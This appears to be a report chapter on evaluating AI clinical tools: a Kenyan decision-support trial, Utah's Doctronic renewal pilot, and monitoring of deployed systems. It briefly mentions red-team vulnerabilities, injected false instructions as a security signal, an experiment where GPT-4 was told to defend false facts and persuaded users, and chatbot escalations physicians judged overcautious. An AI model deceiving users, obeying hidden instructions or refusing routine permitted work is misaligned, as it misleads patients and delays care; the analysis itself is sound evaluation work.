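*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial's results. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who learns something from the tool in one visit may apply it in the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347 of them.

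The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a wrong prescription, a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

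Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). In the raw figures, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were slightly higher with the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.08. The trial's main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, estimated lower odds with the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

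A reversal like this can happen when the groups have a different mix of clinics. Suppose that clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and that the tool cuts failures by a fifth in both:

| Invented example | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

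The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Patients in the real trial were split just as unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. This imbalance is probably why the ratio changed direction, but Agweyu and colleagues neither explain the reversal nor list failures by clinic.

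The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model, and the data included only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

If the failure rate without the tool is 2%, the confidence interval for the rate with it runs from about 1.1% to about 2.2%. In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A modest benefit, no effect and a slight harm are all possible, but the trial makes a halving of failures, the effect the team designed it to detect, unlikely. The claim in the paper's summary that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is too strong, since the trial only failed to show a reduction. Michigan Public errs the other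 way by reporting a 23% decrease without mentioning that the raw count was higher with the tool.

The evidence on safety is equally limited. Fourteen patients in the tool's group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The true odds could be less than a third as high with the tool, or nearly twice as high. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. By the 3/*n* rule, however, finding no attributable events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600, or 250 patients a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it means the trial does not show that serious harm is negligible. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

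An independent safety board reviewed events during the trial, including after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend pausing or ending it. But the team had not set in advance how much extra harm would be unacceptable, so finding no significant difference does not amount to passing a safety gate.

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated 49.4% as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers followed none of the advice in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed it at least partly. Evidently, officers often fell short by acting on only part of a warning. The review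 covered only alerts the tool raised, so it cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous plans received a green tick.

### Why better notes did not settle the question

In the same trial, physicians rated 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both diagnosis and treatment plan. An organisation whose gate was "fewer errors in the notes" would have passed AI Consult twice, even though the trial did not establish that patients did any better.

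Agweyu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rarity of bad outcomes and to a trial designed to detect a larger effect. Many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Even real improvements in reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Recovery also depends on much that happens outside the clinic. Fourteen days may be too short for some benefits to appear, such as fewer errors over later visits. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room to improve than in an ordinary clinic. Officers in the same building may also have passed on what they learned from the tool to colleagues.

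These reasons apply only if there was a benefit that the trial was too weak to detect. It is also possible that much of the improvement was in the notes and not in the care patients received. The trial found no significant difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, in incorrect malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic one, so they may have missed real changes. Still, if better plans were leading to better care, the first signs should have appeared in these measures. Together with the Nigerian result, their absence makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

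The trial may also have tested a weaker programme than the one in the 2025 study. The trial team added no incentives to use the tool. Penda had earlier used coaching and rankings, and treatment errors fell by the larger amount only when these were in place. A hospital that adopts the software without the coaching should not expect the 2025 results.

A much bigger trial could separate these explanations. Bilal Mateen, another of the authors, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The number needed depends on the outcome measured. By a rough calculation using the trial's own assumptions, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to about 1.5% would take about 45,000 patients, and hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. Running the trial for longer would not be enough for Penda, because patients of the same officer tend to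 have similar results and each extra one adds less information. The trial would need several hundred more officers.

It is reasonable to keep using AI Consult in its current form. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, excluding the cost of building and supporting the system. Most of the alerts are sound, and a clinician still makes every decision. The evidence does not justify removing the clinician, because both studies tested the tool with a clinician present.

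A gate for that further step would need a preset limit on serious harm and a measure based more directly on the patient than on the notes. A clinic chain could afford to use the Nigerian method, in which a second clinician examines a random sample of patients without seeing the first plan, and the organisation checks whether the tool brings the two clinicians' plans closer together. This would show whether the advice suits the patient and not just the record, but it would not prove that patients recover faster.

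## Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a chatbot that patients use to renew prescriptions they already have. The chatbot begins by advising physicians and, if the results are good enough, goes on to decide alone, whereas AI Consult left every decision to a clinician. Its maker, Doctronic, is an American company that offers free health advice by chatbot and paid video visits with physicians. The state announced the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calling it the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI system a legal part in deciding renewals.

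The main argument for the pilot is access. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the department, and patients whose prescriptions lapse may go without drugs they need. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside particular state rules for one company for a limited time while it watches the results, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The agency that normally enforces the rules, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, has to agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.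 All three parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months, the office can end it at any time for any reason, and patients keep their right to sue.

### From a photographed bottle to the pharmacy

A patient creates a free account and acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with an AI. An outside service checks their identity, which also prevents people from collecting extra renewals under several accounts. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's. If it can't, it turns the patient away. It then searches Surescripts, a national network that records which prescriptions patients have filled. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

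The chatbot asks medical questions only after that. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, and about any blood tests the patient should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician, who decides. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

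The agreement's list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital, leaving 190.

The chatbot may not start a new drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan in any other way. It may not renew controlled substances, which are legally restricted because people can misuse them. The list also excludes injectable drugs. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle calls that exclusion a deliberate safety choice, although the company hopes to add some later. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

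These limits make the task much safer than prescribing from scratch, because a clinician has already decided that this patient should take this drug at this dose. The main remaining danger is that something about the patient has changed since then.

### The three phases

The agreement reduces the physician's role in steps:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
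| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

Published accounts differ on how much physicians must review before the pilot moves to its next stage. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note from January, gives the threshold as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while the signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot would originally have moved on after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now moves on separately after 250 prescriptions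 in that group. The law firm's count therefore matches the current rule but not the original agreement.

The other conflict is about phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision in phase two, and the 10% sample starts in phase three. The state's list of changes to the contract does not include a reduction in phase two reviews, so the full review still stands.

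The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. If the chatbot makes an error about one patient's kidney disease, it may repeat that error for all of the patient's drugs, so several prescriptions for one patient are weaker evidence of the chatbot's reliability than the same number for different patients.

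The order of the phases is sensible, but phase two is a bigger step than it looks. A physician who reviews a renewal afterwards may find a mistake too late to stop the patient from taking the pills. The agreement sets no deadline for this review. A few days' delay would rarely matter for an allergy tablet, but it could for a blood thinner if the patient has started to bleed.

The bigger gap is that the agreement sets no pass marks for the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the chatbot. The office must approve the move to phase two, so it can refuse if the results are poor. But without pass marks, it has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, when both it and the company have a lot invested in the pilot.

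Utah did better in a later pilot of Legion Health's system, which renews only psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. The system's decisions must match physicians' in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The chatbot escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests,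 the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Chatbot recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| Chatbot recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Chatbot recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Chatbot escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
| Chatbot escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

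The 97% figure is flattering because only the cases in which the first physician objected went to a second one, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If the second physician had reviewed every recommendation and also objected to 9% of them, both would have objected to about 3%, judging by the published figures. At least one would then have objected to about 15% (9 + 9 − 3), and both would have approved only about 85%. The 91% figure better reflects how often a single physician would have sent the renewal straight to the pharmacy.

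Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They saw the chatbot's recommendation before giving their view, and their employer's plans depended on the result. Some of the agreement may be due to automation bias, as in the experiment on false reliance. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had never asked about. The state has started an independent review. The review would be most useful if the reviewers decided each case themselves before seeing the chatbot's decision.

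The 91% is also well below the 99.2% that Doctronic reported before the pilot. The earlier figure came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, cited in its proposal to the state, and measured how often the chatbot's treatment plan matched the clinician's. It was a poor guide to how often physicians would accept a renewal, but because the two figures measure different tasks, the gap does not prove that performance fell.

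An unnecessary escalation delays a patient's medicine, while a wrong renewal may keep someone on a drug that is harming them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. However, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the state described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome". If Doctronic does loosen the system, the extra approvals will be cases that the earlier version would have sent to a physician, so the earlier version's record of agreement on renewals will provide little evidence about them.

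The safety record is encouraging but limited. About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, and the company rated the risk in its reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a physician had to approve every renewal during this period, so the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the chatbot and the physician together. Assessing the chatbot alone requires knowing how many dangerous renewals the physicians stopped.

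The office also received a report from outside testers who had tried to make the system misbehave, a practice called red teaming. They found potential vulnerabilities to users with hostile intent. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that separate blocks prevent the release of controlled substances. This conclusion is reasonable for honest patients, but a patient who wants a drug badly enough may lie to the chatbot, and a reviewing physician who relies on the same conversation may be misled too.

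### What 250 cases can show

Suppose that the chatbot makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent cases contain no serious error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one error would be more than 95%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is too high for very small *n*, so the table gives exact values.

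| Reviewed cases, none with a serious error | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

If no serious errors occurred in phase one under the original rule, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If none occurred in the first two phases combined, the rate could still be as high as 24 in 10,000.

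The limit also applies only to the mix of drugs in the sample. If the 250 cases were spread evenly across the 190 drugs, each drug would have about 1.3 reviews. But a few common drugs probably account for most requests, so many others may not appear in the sample. A drug that makes up one request in 500 has about a 61% chance of being absent from 250 cases.

Pooling the cases can hide a serious fault. Suppose blood thinners make up 2% of requests, or five of the 250 cases, and the chatbot wrongly renews them a fifth of the time. It would still have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting all five right, in which case the fault would go undetected. The 1.2% limit for the pool therefore can't be used to judge the risk to patients on blood thinners.

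The drugs share some risks because the same software checks identities, reads labels and searches for interactions for all of them. So 250 good results on blood pressure pills are evidence that those steps work for other medicines, but not that the chatbot asks a patient on apixaban the right questions about bleeding or interprets the answers correctly.

Counting by group is an improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if these are the groups, the pilot needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before all nine can leave phase one. The class for blood thinners and similar drugs has only five drugs, so each would get 50 reviews on average, which gives an upper limit of about 6%. The class for heart and blood pressure drugs has about 40, so each would get roughly six reviews.

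Reviewing 250 cases for every drug would take 47,500 reviews, which is probably too many for a pilot. The state could instead require 250 reviews for each of a dozen of the most dangerous drugs, or 3,000 in total, and keep requiring a physician's approval for any drug that falls short. Doctronic could also test the chatbot on invented patients, including hundreds who take a blood thinner and mention a warning sign in passing.

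Legion's first gate requires more than 98% agreement, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. A system with exactly four could still have a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. With nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, the most that Legion's second gate allows, that limit falls to about 1.6%. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's first gate, although Legion's narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier.

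An agreement rate is an average, so it can hide the worst errors. The gate therefore needs a separate limit on dangerous renewals, with outside physicians deciding which ones were dangerous. A company can also raise its agreement rate by escalating every hard case, which is safe but defeats the purpose of the tool.

### The dispute over removing the physician

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, even if it looks like paperwork, in which the physician checks for side effects and new interactions, adjusts the dose and makes sure the drug still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

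The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote to the board's chair that a renewal request may be when a physician discovers that a condition is getting worse. This is a good objection to judging the pilot by agreement rates. The chatbot may be right to renew a patient's inhaler, and every reviewer may agree, even though the patient missed a conversation that would have revealed a new heart problem.

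The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that patients were receiving the normal standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every decision. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes, and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

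This is a good answer about phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases. For those, the state relied on the promise that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which is hard to assess without a pass mark. On its web page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, Doctronic also told patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", which describes the later phases and contradicts the state's account of the current one.

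The state's stronger argument is that the board was comparing the chatbot with an ideal. In practice, a clinician covering for a colleague may have a queue of requests and little time for each. Utah also lets pharmacists give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. If many patients now get a cursory check or no medicine at all, a fairly careful chatbot could be an improvement.

Which side is right depends on how good ordinary renewals are, which the pilot won't measure. Doctronic has to compare its chatbot with physicians' judgments and accepted standards, not with patients who renew in the usual way. A useful first step would be to have independent physicians judge a mix of the chatbot's renewals and ordinary ones from Utah clinics, without knowing which is which. If they also objected to a tenth of the ordinary renewals, the 91% would look much better.

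The parties also disagree about who is accountable once physicians stop checking. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the state tells patients in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". Under the agreement, however, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled, though the patient can still sue. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after approval and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original did.

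### What the chatbot does not know

Much of the board's concern is about how much patient information the chatbot has. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has collected. A full medical record also contains test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and specialists' notes, any of which might be a reason to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether the chatbot should need access to that record.

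The office pointed out that emergency physicians often prescribe without a full record, but it acknowledged that their situation is different because they can examine the patient and the treatment is usually short. A pharmacist who gives an emergency refill may know the customer. The chatbot cannot examine patients and does not know them, and it renews drugs for long-term conditions, where gradual changes in kidney function or blood pressure matter most. The office's account therefore implies that missing information is most dangerous in the kind of prescribing the pilot covers.

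The office considered three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could obtain the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit. The middle option was to recommend both and record the reason if the patient declined. The third was to change nothing. The office chose the middle option, arguing that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most, including the 22% of Utah adults without a primary care provider.

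People without a provider could still have taken the free video visit, which weakens that argument. The strict rule would have excluded only those who had no available record and refused the visit. The office also argued that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, for which the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant. Finally, the office counted the physician's review in phase one as a reason not to require the record, but that review ends in phase two, when the record would matter most.

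The memo's proposals for individual drugs are more convincing:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before each renewal; limit the first to 30 days; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
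| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules keep physicians involved where a mistake could do the most damage and let the chatbot handle simpler renewals. They are a better use of physicians' time than reviewing random samples. If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, 10,000 renewals would include about ten harmful ones, and a random 10% review would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

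The office also wanted Doctronic to drop terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and would owe at most $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Its published list of changes to the contract includes only the new counting rule and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, so it is unclear how many of the other proposals have taken effect.

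### The position in late 2026

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. The original 12 months ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ from that month, the pilot would continue only if the office decided to extend it.

Meanwhile, the state has expanded the sandbox. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in early October the state announced three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. One of the three companies, August AI, will renew routine prescriptions, and another, Expect Fitness, will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had started by 8 October.

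The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system issues first-time prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that uses photographs of an adult's face and the person's answers to set questions to choose among approved acne treatments applied to the skin. It does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

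By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% after 100 cases without one. That rate would be alarming for a blood thinner but is easier to accept for an acne cream, since most bad reactions are mild and clear up when the patient stops using it. The office says it is likewise less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. The more serious danger is that the spot in the photograph is something other than acne, such as an early skin cancer, and 100 patients may not include a single such case.

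Federal law remains a problem for all of these pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can therefore continue for now, but the FDA's inaction is neither approval of the systems nor evidence that they are safe.

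## What to monitor after release

Once Utah's chatbot reaches its third phase, physicians will read only a small share of its renewals, and the state will depend on samples and reports to notice problems. Any organisation that reduces its review is in the same position. It needs signals that change when the tool becomes less safe, and a plan for responding when they do. The signals that are easiest to collect are often poor indicators of declining safety.

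### The NIST inquiry

In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, asked practitioners how they monitor AI systems after release. It held three workshops in April and May, for 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from its AI Consortium. Staff sorted their notes from the workshops and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. NIST published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues.

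The six monitoring categories in this table apply to AI systems of any kind. The last column adds a signal that would suit a tool for planning evacuations.

| Category | What it covers | Signal for an evacuation planner |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled plans with a serious flaw, such as a route over a closed bridge |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Share of plans that arrive too late or use outdated road data |
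| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Share of wrong recommendations that planners accept |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | How often the tool obeys a false instruction that testers hide in an incoming report |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and internal rules | Number of plans that took effect without the required approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Evacuation times by neighbourhood, to see whether the same areas always come last |

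A tool can do well in five of these categories and still be dangerous. It might be fast, secure, properly authorised and right 95% of the time, while planners approve its wrong recommendations without checking them. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected them.

The most basic gap practitioners described is the lack of a baseline. Many organisations don't know how well the tool or their unaided staff performed before release, so they can't tell whether a later figure is bad. Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", which define how large a change must be to require a review or correction. One said it was unclear what the plan was after someone found an anomaly.

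Even with a baseline, the correct answers needed to judge current performance may be late, expensive to obtain or missing. User feedback is a poor substitute, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Records may be scattered across several systems, and staff may be using AI tools on personal accounts that the organisation can't see. Monitoring can also threaten privacy or security. One participant asked how to monitor a tool on a secure network with no outside connection, which is a practical problem for military users.

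The inquiry is good evidence that experienced people lack agreed methods. It does not show how common each problem is, and it tested no monitoring method, so an organisation still has to work out which signals to trust.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Software can log the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that users follow, at almost no cost. A high rate looks like a sign that the tool is useful. But suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and two teams use it:

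| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Overrides that were correct | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Both teams accept 90% of recommendations, but only Team B lets errors through. It accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, so its review works no better on average than rejecting every tenth recommendation unread.

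The acceptance rate mixes two different quantities:

acceptance rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*,

where *q* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* is the share of right ones that users accept, and *b* is the share of wrong ones that they accept. Overreliance is *b*, and the acceptance rate can't reveal it. With *q* at 0.9 and an acceptance rate of 90%, *b* could be zero, as in Team A, or 100%, if a team accepted all ten wrong recommendations and 80 of the right ones.

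A rise in the acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or users may have stopped checking its recommendations. Making the rate a target would be harmful. If managers demanded 95% acceptance, Team A would have to accept at least five wrong recommendations to meet the target.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject or change, has the same defect. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites a pooled override rate near 90% for alerts in clinical software (49% to 96% across studies). That could mean the alerts were poor or that tired staff were dismissing good ones, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Adding override accuracy, the share of overrides that were correct, helps. It is 100% for Team A and 10% for Team B. But a team that rejected one wrong recommendation and accepted nine other wrong ones would also score 100%. Measuring only caught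 errors has the opposite problem, since a team that rejected everything would catch them all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

To tell whether teams are checking the tool's recommendations, the organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can plant known errors among correct advice in training cases. If a drill includes 20 planted errors, a team that checks carefully should reject nearly all of them, while a team that approves most advice without checking will probably accept about 18. The errors should be planted only in training, because one that slipped into a live plan could kill someone.

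The other way is for experts to judge a random sample of recommendations later, including accepted ones, without seeing what the team did. If they reviewed 30 of the 90 recommendations that Team B accepted, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error, but they would find none among those Team A accepted.

Expert review covers the errors the tool actually makes, but it requires many cases when errors are rare. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 100 will contain about one error, which is too few to judge how well reviewers catch errors. Planting errors solves that problem, but staff may be more alert in a drill than during normal work, and designers can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Drills also need enough planted errors, because by the 3/*n* rule, a team that catches all 30 might still miss up to 10% of such errors.

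Experiments with planted errors suggest that AI mistakes mislead many skilled people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Despite this training, those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

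A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The setup was artificial, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, but they show that experience only partly protects readers from wrong suggestions.

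### Measuring reliance on a whole plan

A plan that someone has developed over an hour of conversation with the tool is harder to classify as accepted or rejected than a single recommendation. They may keep half of it, or accept the tool's reasoning and then choose a different option. The tool may also have influenced which questions they asked. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) argues that the usual measures of agreement fail in such cases and proposes several replacements.

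One measure to monitor is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the tool's draft into the final text, usually divided by the text's length. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how important a change is. For example, rewriting the introduction in a friendlier tone produces a much larger edit distance than correcting "north bridge" to "south bridge", even though the two-letter correction might save a convoy.

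Tracking acceptance by component suits planning better than tracking it for whole plans. The organisation divides each plan into parts, such as routes, vehicles, fuel, shelters and timing, and records whether planners kept, changed or removed each one. If they often change the routes but never the fuel estimates, either the estimates are very good or nobody is checking them. The organisation could find out which by planting errors in the fuel estimates and seeing whether planners correct them.

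Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, calling it overreliance when someone relies on the tool and doesn't achieve the desired result. In planning, that outcome may take days or weeks to emerge. It is also a poor measure for a single plan, because the success of an evacuation, for example, depends on the storm's path as well as the quality of the plan. Outcomes are more useful across many similar cases, or when experts can compare the result with what the planners knew at the time.

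All of these measures come after the planner has finished. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of overreliance while people were still working. The 77 participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and ranked 15 items by importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert. They had 15 minutes for each attempt.

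The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4, to give false information and to defend it if challenged. They prepared 20 false facts for the trip and 11 for the article, and scored overreliance by the share that survived in the participant's final answer. For the survival task, they compared each person's rankings with and without the model. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and software grouped similar stretches of activity. Five patterns were associated with overreliance:

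| Behaviour | Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
| Starting | Trip, article | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the model | Survival | Returned to the model for each ranking | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
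| Editing | Article | Moved long blocks of text | Corrected particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Survival | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern |

The last pattern should worry anyone who manages planners, because questioning the tool looks like diligence. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the model and "it convinced me". The model had been instructed to defend its errors, which probably made this outcome more common than it would be in ordinary use. Still, someone who doubts a road closure should check with the road authority rather than ask the tool again.

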